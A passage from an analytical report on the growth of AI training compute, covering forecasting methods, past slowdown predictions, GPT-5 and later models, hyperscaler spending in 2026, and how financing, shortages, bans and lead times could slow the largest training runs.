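where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the growth rate. The term τ comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which moves the forecast further off course every year. With m at 5, the typical error is five times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead (arithmetic). Around a fixed line whose position and slope the forecaster knew exactly, errors would not keep growing with distance.

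The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could explain the difference by assuming that part of each shock repeats in the following year:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = b + vₜ + θ × vₜ₋₁

Farmer and Lafond chose a value of 0.63 for θ because it fits the errors well. With this value, a shock grows to 1.63 times its original size and stays there, so a series falls further behind after a setback instead of catching up. If the setback leaves the series behind by a factor of 2 in one year, it is behind by a factor of about 3.1 (2^1.63) in the next. The evidence for such a large θ is indirect, however, and a weighted average of estimates from the separate series is only 0.25. Some of the effect may also come from using yearly averages, which can make successive changes look related when they are not.

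Growth rates were steadier than levels. Forecasts improved when Farmer and Lafond used more years of past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they tried in their main comparison. If growth rates had often changed permanently, old data would have made the forecasts worse. Trends did sometimes break, but not sharply or often enough to make forecasting useless. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead, though few series are long enough to check this.

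The study is therefore evidence against assuming that a series must return to its fitted line. In the example of the two-year standstill, a forecaster who expects an immediate return to the old line predicts a level of 1,024 in year five. One who applies the old growth rate to the latest value predicts 64. Farmer and Lafond's method predicts even less, because the two years without growth also lower the estimated growth rate. It predicts about 12 if that rate is estimated from five yearly changes and about 38 if it is estimated from 16 (arithmetic).

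These forecasts don't consider why growth stopped. A random walk describes the average behavior of many series, but a particular series can still catch up if something causes it to, such as unused chips or money that investors have held back. Anyone who predicts catch-up has to name such a cause, because the old trend would not itself cause a catch-up.

The choice of technologies also limits what the study can show about ceilings. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, so the sample favours technologies that kept getting cheaper.

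A more serious limit for training compute is that the data are mostly unit costs, such as dollars per transistor, with a few prices. The closest counterpart in AI is price-performance, which is the inverse of a unit cost. But more of the growth in training compute comes from spending on the largest machines, which depends on how much companies decide to buy. Farmer and Lafond also looked briefly at quantities, and their early work suggests that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential trends. The growth rate of wind power changed sharply around 1988, and a 1980 forecast of nuclear power based only on past production would have proved far too optimistic by 2015.

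## Has the growth of training compute slowed before?

Since 2018 several analysts have concluded that the growth of training compute was about to slow or had already slowed. They were partly right, since the compute used in the largest runs grew by roughly 10x a year in the mid-2010s and has grown by about 4x a year since about 2018. But growth slowed while budgets were still rising, so the slowdown is poor evidence about how lower budgets would affect growth.

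### A doubling every 3.4 months

The fast early rate comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 analysis usually called "AI and Compute". OpenAI chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. It counted the operations directly for most of them and estimated the rest from the hardware, usually assuming 33 percent utilisation. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model that ran on two graphics chips, and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly 10x a year.

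OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014 most results used one to eight graphics processing units (GPUs), and from 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually but thought it could last "several more years", because the hardware for the largest runs still cost only a few million dollars and companies had many more chips they could move to training. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, made a bolder prediction to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that such growth would continue for five more years on existing hardware technology.

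Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research project AI Impacts, worked out when the bill would become unaffordable:

years left = log₁₀(largest possible budget ÷ present cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. Compute per run was growing tenfold in just under a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company that could spend $20 billion on one run would reach its limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government, spending 1 percent of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project, would reach its limit in 5 to 6 years. Specialised hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would delay these limits by only three or four years.

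In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, another guest post there, Garfinkel drew a gloomier conclusion from the same data. If people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had overestimated what a given amount of compute achieved and how long the growth could last. Garfinkel therefore expected AI progress to slow fairly soon.

The tenfold growth ended for some reason other than exhausted budgets. Carey calculated that companies would reach their spending limit between early 2022 and early 2023 at the latest. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $100 million according to OpenAI, one two-hundredth of the $20 billion in Carey's calculation. This does not refute Carey's argument, which treated those dates as upper bounds and allowed for an earlier end.

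*"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) was the first clear announcement that growth in training compute had slowed. Lyzhov added recent large models to OpenAI's chart and found that the record had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. A model on the earlier trend would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The near-standstill did not last. GPT-4 came out within two years of the post and used more than 60 times as much compute as GPT-3.

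### Two forecasts from Georgetown

In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) extended OpenAI's trend line until it ran into limits on money, chips and engineering. At Google's cloud prices, and with chips always running at full speed, GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million to train. The model that the trend required for the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. By May 2023 the cost would have matched the $13 billion spent on the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 it would have exceeded US GDP. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, that last point would be delayed only until May 2027.

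The supply of chips implied a similar date. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year, which was probably too high. Even so, by the end of 2025 a single training run on the trend line would have needed every chip in every data center for three years. A tenfold error in their estimate would move the date by only a year, because the trend line rose tenfold a year.

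The timing of the engineering limit was harder to predict. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so developers had to split them across many, and larger models required more communication between chips. Some experts doubted that developers could split the work much further. Lohn and Musser also saw signs that growth had already begun to fall behind the trend, because GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date. They estimated that the trend could last two to three more years at most.

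They were right about the line. By March 2023 it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 90 times the estimate for GPT-4 (arithmetic). The engineering limit proved looser than the doubters thought. The largest system that Lohn and Musser described had 4,480 GPUs, while GPT-4 ran on around 25,000, according to leaked data that the news site Transformer cites in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

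Lohn and Musser's wider conclusion, that AI would have to turn from more compute towards better algorithms and narrower applications, has held up less well. Algorithms did improve, but the largest runs also kept growing about fourfold a year. Oddly, Lohn and Musser had predicted the next step fairly well. They guessed that GPT-4 would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million, both about twice the later figures. A run of that size was enough to keep training compute growing fourfold a year, but far too small for tenfold growth.

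Almost two years later, Lohn (2023) tested for a slowdown in *Scaling AI*, using Epoch AI's data on models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the previous record holder. Lohn fitted a straight line and a line with one kink to the logarithm of training compute, then compared them by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how closely each line fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. The BIC favoured the kinked line by 32, and Lohn counts a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence.

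Lohn thought diminishing returns had probably caused the slowdown. On one set of programming problems, raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the success rate from about 64 to 74 percent, and even a trillion dollars would raise it only to about 91 percent. Companies seemed more reluctant to spend, and users of the model repository Hugging Face mostly downloaded small models. The gaps between OpenAI's releases had also grown, from about 250 days between the first two GPT models to 500 and then 1,000, and OpenAI said it was not training a GPT-5.

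These gaps are better explained by slower growth than by growth coming to an end. Each generation used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, which is growth of about 29x a year over a 500-day gap and about 5x a year over a 1,000-day gap. The slower rate is close to the one that has held since. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, whereas the next large model would have arrived in autumn 2028 if the gaps had kept doubling. The reluctance to spend did not last either. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

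### Was the fall from 10x to 4x real?

The most careful tests are in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, the source of the 4.2x growth rate. It compared steady exponential growth with three alternatives: a change in the growth rate, a jump in level together with a new rate, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. None of the three was robustly better than steady growth for the 333 notable models since 2010 with a compute estimate. The result is not decisive, because when Epoch AI refitted the curves to a thousand random resamplings of the data, the change in rate beat steady growth in 42 percent of them, and the jump with a new rate did so in 46 percent.

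The evidence for a change in the growth rate is much clearer among the ten largest models at each date. A trend with a break fit the data better than steady growth in every resampling, with a BIC difference of 21 without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero and 38 with them. The best estimate for the date of the break is early 2018, though anything from late 2016 to mid-2019 is plausible. The finding of no robust break therefore applies to notable models as a whole, most of which were never near the frontier.

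How large the slowdown looks depends heavily on which models one counts.

| Analysis | Models included | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Well-known results with high compute | 2012 to 2018 | about 10x |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Models unusually large for their date | 2016 to 2022 | 2.3x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at each date | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9x |
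| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest, without the two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest, with the two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x |

A forecaster who had projected forward from GPT-3 at the second row's 2.3x growth rate would have expected the largest model of March 2023 to use about a sixth of the compute that GPT-4 is thought to have used (arithmetic). Epoch AI has since dropped that definition of a large model, partly because it was more sensitive to outliers.

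AlphaGo Zero distorts the trend most. It lay about 50 times above the line that Lohn and Musser extended, while GPT-3 lay about five times below it (arithmetic), so comparing the two directly makes growth appear to have almost stopped. But the break in the trend still appears without the AlphaGo models, and the fast growth rate that OpenAI found doesn't depend on them either. By OpenAI's estimates, Google's 2016 translation system used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or growth of about 11x a year over four years.

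The growth of training compute did slow, but by less than the fall from OpenAI's 10x to 4.2x suggests. Calculated on a logarithmic scale, about half of that fall is the step from 10x to 6.9x for the ten largest models in Epoch AI's data, which reflects a different sample and period. The other half, from 6.9x to 4.2x, reflects the break. The real slowdown was probably somewhat larger than this second step, because the period behind the 6.9x includes two years after the break.

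Epoch AI is not confident about the cause, but suggests that there was an overhang, meaning unused room to enlarge training runs quickly. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware researchers could get, so they could grow much faster than the hardware did. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, developers needed large dedicated machines, and growth slowed to the pace at which they could build them. This fits OpenAI's account, in which the field went from using a handful of chips to hundreds within a few years. Growth later slowed for language models too. Training compute for the ten largest grew by about 5x a year after mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models of other kinds, and considerably faster before that.

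If this explanation is right, the years of 10x growth were a one-time catch-up with existing hardware, so they don't show how fast training compute would grow after a pause in spending, unless the pause left a similar amount of hardware unused.

### GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. No earlier main GPT model had used less than its predecessor. The press had claimed since the previous autumn that larger training runs were no longer worthwhile, and GPT-5 seemed to confirm this.

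OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes the ranking as very likely and the exact numbers as uncertain. It attributes the drop to changes in post-training, in which developers refine a model for particular uses after pre-training it to predict text from a very large body of data. Most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found new post-training methods for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training.

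This explains how OpenAI could manage with less training compute, but a model of GPT-4.5's size with the new post-training would presumably have been better still. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had no time to make one. The new methods needed specially prepared data and many experiments, which take more time and compute on larger models. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at programming, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023.

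OpenAI was also short of chips. Another hundredfold step from GPT-4 would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run needed at least 200,000 GPUs and would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's 500,000 for three months. By one estimate, OpenAI was already using 44 percent of its compute to serve users. Even GPT-4.5 had been too large for a single cluster, according to a talk by OpenAI's chief system architect quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. The Transformer article relies heavily on Epoch AI's analysis, so the two are not independent evidence.

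Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the shortage did not come from a budget cut. Epoch also thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. The spending estimates are based on press reports of OpenAI's projections, and the 2024 figure assumes that OpenAI spreads the cost of its research chips over two years. If OpenAI spreads it over four, the 2024 figure works out to about $7 billion, still less than $9 billion.

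GPT-5 also did not interrupt the growth of the largest runs, because xAI had released Grok 4, with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a month earlier. But the largest models were no longer necessarily the best. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which works out to growth of at most 1.6x a year. Compute growth slowed sharply in 2025 among the best models, but not among the largest.

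Epoch AI predicted that the slowdown would be brief. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 percent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after two tenfold increases, or eight months. Further increases would then cost as much as larger pre-training runs. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless data or suitable training tasks ran short.

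That prediction seems to have come true. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind reasoning models. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that the chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation and that there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next.

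It is unclear whether Astra has returned to the earlier growth trend. A run on 100,000 of these chips for 90 days, at 40 percent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, would use about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. A longer run or a switch to 8-bit arithmetic could make up the difference, but OpenAI has disclosed neither the run's length nor its number format. You's forecast in late 2025 was that no pre-training run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

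### The AI winters

Premature announcements of a slowdown have been common. Those from 2021 to 2023 correctly described the end of tenfold growth but were easy to misread as describing the end of all rapid growth, and the headlines about GPT-5 wrongly presented one company's choice of method as a limit. Developers' budgets kept rising throughout, so these episodes show that growth in training compute can slow without a fall in spending. They don't show what a sustained fall would do.

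The closest thing to a test of whether slower investment matters comes from 1959 to 2012. In an addendum to its 2018 analysis, OpenAI estimated the training compute of prominent systems from that period and found that it doubled about every two years. The period includes the "AI winters", when funders lost interest in the field, yet OpenAI concluded that booms and winters had only a small effect on the compute used to train individual systems.

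Growth through past AI winters does not show that today's growth could survive one as easily. Compute then doubled every two years, or grew about 1.4x a year, which is roughly what cheaper and faster chips would have supplied on a constant budget. Spending on the largest runs can hardly have been growing, so a loss of funding would have removed little of the growth. Rising budgets now directly supply about half of the growth, and they have not yet gone through a winter. OpenAI also aimed only for the right order of magnitude in its estimates for the earlier period, and errors of that size could easily hide a halving of compute that lasted several years.

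## Is spending on AI data centers slowing, and what could slow it?

The largest buyers' accounts from October 2026 show no sign of a slowdown yet. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment (capital expenditure). That was 84 percent more than a year earlier and 22 percent more than in the second quarter, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a blog post that adds up the companies' results (Fitzgerald, 2026).

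The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026) cites a growth estimate by the bank UBS that implies they spent about $380 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure could be a tenth too low, because analysts treat leased equipment differently. Allowing for this, the figures imply that spending grew 1.5x to 1.7x in 2025 and will grow 1.7x to 1.9x in 2026 if the companies spend what they expect.

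| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $79 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The companies have not yet given spending figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Meta intends to keep investing heavily but gave no estimate, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them.

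The 2026 plans do contain one weak sign of a slowdown. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, hardly more than they spent in the third (arithmetic). But quarterly spending is uneven, since Amazon alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the third quarter's increase, and the companies have mostly raised their plans during the year.

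### What forecasters expect

Forecasters expect spending to keep rising in 2027, though more slowly than in 2026. UBS, the only forecaster cited here with figures for 2028, expects spending to level off that year.

| Forecaster and date | Companies covered | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July 2026 | Hyperscalers (owners of the largest cloud data centers) | $673 billion | $840 billion | $890 billion |
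| TrendForce, October 2026 | Nine cloud providers, four of them Chinese | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | no figure |
| UBS, November 2026 | Hyperscalers, SpaceX and smaller AI cloud companies | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Moody's, late 2026 | Five hyperscalers and CoreWeave | over $800 billion | over $1 trillion | no figure |

In July, UBS expected AI spending to grow 76 percent in 2026, 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028. The dollar amounts for the last two years are calculated from those rates. The November forecast, reported in Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*, implies growth of 40 percent in 2027 and 7 percent in 2028. If spending on the largest training machine followed that path, and number formats and run length kept contributing as before, training compute would grow almost threefold in 2027 and about twofold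 in 2028 (arithmetic).

These forecasts are made for investors and have recently been too low. Within weeks of the July forecast, the four companies' own plans for 2026 added up to at least $720 billion. The later forecast of $1 trillion covers more companies than the July figure of $673 billion, so the difference between them overstates the error. UBS attributes 80 percent of its $1 trillion to the four and SpaceX. The investor site aktiencheck.de calculates roughly $86 billion for SpaceX in *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Subtracting that leaves about $715 billion for the four, about 6 percent above the July estimate if that covered the same companies. TrendForce, a market research firm, has also raised its forecast of spending growth in 2027 from 50 to 60 percent, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

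Dan Ives, a technology investor known for optimism, used to expect the growth rate of spending to peak in 2028 or 2029 and now expects it to peak in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Dan Ives Sees Cash Flow Rebound In MSFT, META, GOOGL, AMZN*. UBS raised its spending forecast for every year but still expects almost no growth in 2028. UBS underestimated the boom and may also be wrong about when it ends, so its forecast for 2028 deserves little confidence. The forecast does show that a stall within two years is a common expectation among investors.

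### Why the totals are a poor guide to the largest machines

The largest training machine accounts for a small part of this spending. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, estimated the cost of a leading site that the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. Its 400,000 Nvidia chips, with their servers and networking, would cost about $27 billion, and buildings, power supply and cooling would add $15 billion. The total of about $42 billion is about 6 percent of what the four largest buyers plan to spend in 2026 (arithmetic). Total spending could fall sharply and still be enough to build a larger machine than any so far.

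Much of the rest pays for ordinary cloud services and inference, which means running finished models for users. Some of it has little to do with computing. For example, only 65 percent of Amazon's third-quarter spending went to its cloud business (arithmetic).

Data centers can outlast the servers in them, so a company with enough buildings could also spend less for a while and still buy as many new chips. Alphabet expects servers to last six years and data centers seven to forty. In the third quarter, it put about 35 percent of its technical investment into data centers, close to the share that Nesov estimates for Abilene, and the rest into servers and networking.

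Higher component prices raise spending without adding computing power. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects more expensive components, along with larger shipments, to increase cloud providers' spending in 2027. If spending rises 60 percent while equipment of a given speed becomes 10 percent more expensive, the computing power purchased grows only about 45 percent.

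The totals also leave out machines that a company rents. Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, so other investors bear most of the construction cost. Meta will pay to lease the data centers starting in 2028 and 2029. Many of the totals also omit SpaceX, although its AI business uses Colossus 2.

### Weak returns and dearer finance

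When companies lose funding, they order fewer chips. Shortages and building bans don't take away funding, but companies get less for their money or have to wait. A safety pause stops training while suppliers keep installing chips. Funding is the obvious worry at the end of 2026 because the largest buyers are spending nearly all the cash their businesses generate.

The four largest buyers' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, and it was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Meta (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion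 from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*.

Lenders have become more cautious. Masoni cites figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, showing that investors' bids for new bonds fell from nearly five times the amount on sale in February to less than twice in July. In June the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that disappointing returns could lead to a sudden withdrawal of finance and turn the boom into a long bust.

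According to Moody's figures in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, the five largest US hyperscalers and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had $644 billion in cash flow after dividends in the year to June 2026. They will invest more than $800 billion in 2026. Without outside money, they would have to cut that spending by roughly a fifth or more (arithmetic). A cut of a fifth would put training compute only about two months behind its old trend if budgets then went back to doubling every year. The larger effect would come later, because spending could then grow no faster than the companies' cash flow.

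There are good reasons to doubt that companies will cut spending soon. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent in the year to the third quarter, and revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose 48 percent. Alphabet held $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, and Moody's thinks most hyperscalers can take on more debt. The companies have also committed to purchases far in advance, with Alphabet alone reporting $924 billion in future commitments. These commitments make spending slow to fall, but they also leave the companies less room to adjust if revenue disappoints.

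Investors already reward restraint in some cases. Alphabet lost about 12 percent of its market value in a day after its October results. Oracle's shares rose almost 11 percent when it announced plans to limit outside financing, according to Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI* (2026). Oracle raised $43 billion in debt in its 2026 fiscal year, according to IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026). It is also supplying the servers at Abilene, so a credit squeeze could delay a leading training machine even if richer companies kept building.

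UBS expects delays to particular projects and mergers among weaker cloud companies, but not a broad collapse. It would revise this view if AI developers' revenue growth slowed markedly, if customers used less of the available cloud capacity, or if larger investments stopped producing better models. The length of a slowdown would depend on its cause. A temporary cash squeeze might pass in a year or two, since Oracle expects positive free cash flow in the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, and Ives expects the four largest buyers' cash flow to start recovering in the second half of 2027. If customers did not want the product at a profitable price, lenders would have no reason to return that soon.

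### What one company can afford

Spending can also stop growing without a crisis, because the next machine costs more than one company can pay. Nesov (2025) makes this argument in *Slowdown After 2028* and estimates that the speed of a leading training machine was on course to rise about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55x a year. A machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and the computing hardware at Abilene was to cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026, so cost was growing about 2.35x a year.

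At that rate the leading machine would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered $140 billion just about plausible, but $770 billion out of reach unless AI had become an enormous commercial success by then. If spending stayed flat, training compute would grow only 1.4x a year in this estimate, so repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth Nesov projected for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

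Growth in spending since then has made the 2028 machine look more affordable. If buildings and power cost as much relative to chips as at Abilene, the machine would cost about $220 billion (our calculation), which is what Amazon alone plans to invest in 2026. The 2030 machine still looks extreme because its computing hardware would cost more than the four largest buyers combined plan to spend this year.

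The date of the limit changes little with the assumed growth in cost. If cost grew 2x a year from $25 billion in 2026, instead of 2.35x, it would reach $800 billion in 2031, only a year later (arithmetic). Cheaper chips would help more, but the gain would come only once. In the comments on the post, one reader objected that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink. Nesov replied that removing them could cut the cost of a machine by at most 60 percent, which would save less than three of the 22 years.

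The weak point of the argument is the spending ceiling, which depends on how much revenue AI brings in, and nobody knows that for 2030. Spending could also slow before it reaches the ceiling, because a company may decide that the next machine isn't worth its price even when it could raise the money. The tenfold growth of the 2010s ended long before budgets reached the limits Carey had calculated.

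Nesov's later note in the *Shortform* puts the largest models of 2026 at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a quarter of the 2025 post's estimate for Abilene and already below the trend of 4x a year from GPT-3. Its guess for 2031 is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which implies growth of 2.9x a year from 2026. The 2025 post's estimate for 2028 was 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and three more years at 1.4x would bring that to 1.4 × 10²⁹ (arithmetic). Growth slows at different times in the two projections, but their 2031 figures are close. Neither projection is based on disclosed figures for the 2026 models, so the apparent shortfall is also a guess.

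If companies reach the limit of what they can afford, the slowdown is likely to last longer than one from any of the other causes. A credit squeeze can end, but a company at its limit has to wait for its revenue to grow or for computing to get cheaper, so growth would continue at a slower rate.

### Shortages of memory and power

Shortages are already holding back construction. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, or about 3 percent, because outside suppliers of computing capacity were late. It was the only one of the four largest buyers to cut its plan. Moody's expects US data center construction to be slower and more expensive than planned.

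Memory will be scarce for at least the next two years. According to Moody's, buyers have already reserved nearly all the memory that will be produced for AI systems in 2027 and 2028. The power shortage could take longer to resolve. A grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, so several US projects are building their own power plants, which avoids the wait but costs more.

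A shortage can slow the growth of computing power without lowering spending. Buyers who compete for a fixed supply of memory bid up its price, so their capital expenditure rises even though they receive no more of it. Total spending could therefore grow 60 percent in 2027 even if growth in computing power had slowed. Unlike a company that has lost funding, one that can't get its equipment on time still has the money to buy it later. The shortages in memory and power are therefore more likely to cause a delay of a few years than a permanent change, unless new factories and power plants keep falling behind demand.

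### Bans on new data centers

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first US state to halt construction of large new data centers, with a one-year moratorium. Masoni reports that the state acted because of rising power costs, strained water supplies and burdens on local communities. The research firm Empirical estimates that about 70 percent of US data center projects face some local opposition.

Political opposition to data centers may grow. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, Ives estimated that 10 percent of planned data centers might never be built. The next day, Ives wrote that investors could stop worrying about overbuilding. Ives published no calculation with either remark, and the estimate is best read as an investor's first reaction to the election.

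Even if the estimate is right, a 10 percent loss would set training compute back by only about a month at growth of 4x a year, assuming it reduced the largest machine in the same proportion. A ban in one state mostly moves construction to other states, and the largest sites so far are outside New York. New York's moratorium applies to new construction, so companies can still put newer chips into existing buildings there.

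Bans would matter more if many states adopted them together, or if they stopped large sites but allowed small ones. Developers could respond to a size limit by spreading a training run over several smaller sites. States can renew a one-year moratorium, and a developer planning a building that should last for decades has to account for that risk. Some projects may therefore move elsewhere permanently even if the ban ends on time.

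### Safety pauses

A developer can also stop training because it does not trust its safeguards. This interrupts training compute directly, without changing the budget. Chips already on order still arrive, construction continues, and the developer can use the idle machines to serve customers or test its models. Capital expenditure could therefore reach a record in the same quarter that the largest training run is halted.

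The direct loss from a short pause is small. Training compute that grows 4x a year rises by about 12 percent in a month and 41 percent in three, so a developer that pauses for three months and then resumes at the old rate would be about 30 percent below its old trend. The gap could be smaller, because the developer's stock of chips would have grown during the pause. A pause at one company also would not affect the size of the world's largest training run if a competitor carried on.

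A long pause across the whole industry could also reduce funding for data centers. Fitzgerald expects a trillion dollars of spending in 2027 "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market", meaning a deliberate slowdown. Lenders and shareholders are funding data centers because they expect the companies to have better models to sell. If those models came a year late, the companies would face a year of debt payments and chip depreciation without the expected revenue. Companies with little cash of their own would probably cut their orders first.

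## How soon would lower spending reach the largest training runs?

Lower spending would probably take a year or more to affect the largest training runs, and perhaps three. A company that cuts its budget today still receives the chips and buildings it has already ordered, and it can train a larger model by using machines that now do other work. When it starts spending again, it faces the same delays in getting new machines.

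### From a decision to a working machine

The lead time is the time between deciding to build computing capacity and using it. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho estimated how it grows with project size. Each sum in the table is the amount a developer has to invest in compute before the corresponding step becomes the main obstacle, so the last sum is not the price of a chip factory.

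| Main obstacle | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero | Google Cloud needs at most three days' notice |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year | Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to a research machine |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years | xAI built Colossus in 122 days, far faster than usual |
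| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years | Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene two years after construction began |
| Re-equipping an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | The main supplier, ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years | Construction of TSMC's factory in Arizona takes about three years, not counting permits |

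Taken together, these estimates mean that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

Long lead times alone need not slow growth, because a company that always planned three years ahead could still open a larger machine every year. Edelman and Ho's argument also depends on the assumption that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once. By their figures, enlarging Colossus a thousandfold would cost roughly $10 trillion, and nobody knows what such a machine would earn. (When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.) Investors would instead pay for a smaller increase, perhaps tenfold, and see how much revenue it produced before paying for the next.

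If investors wait for each tenfold step to go into use before funding the next, each step takes at least as long as the lead time. By arithmetic, a lead time of two years then limits growth to 3.2x a year, three years to 2.2x, and four and a half years to 1.7x.

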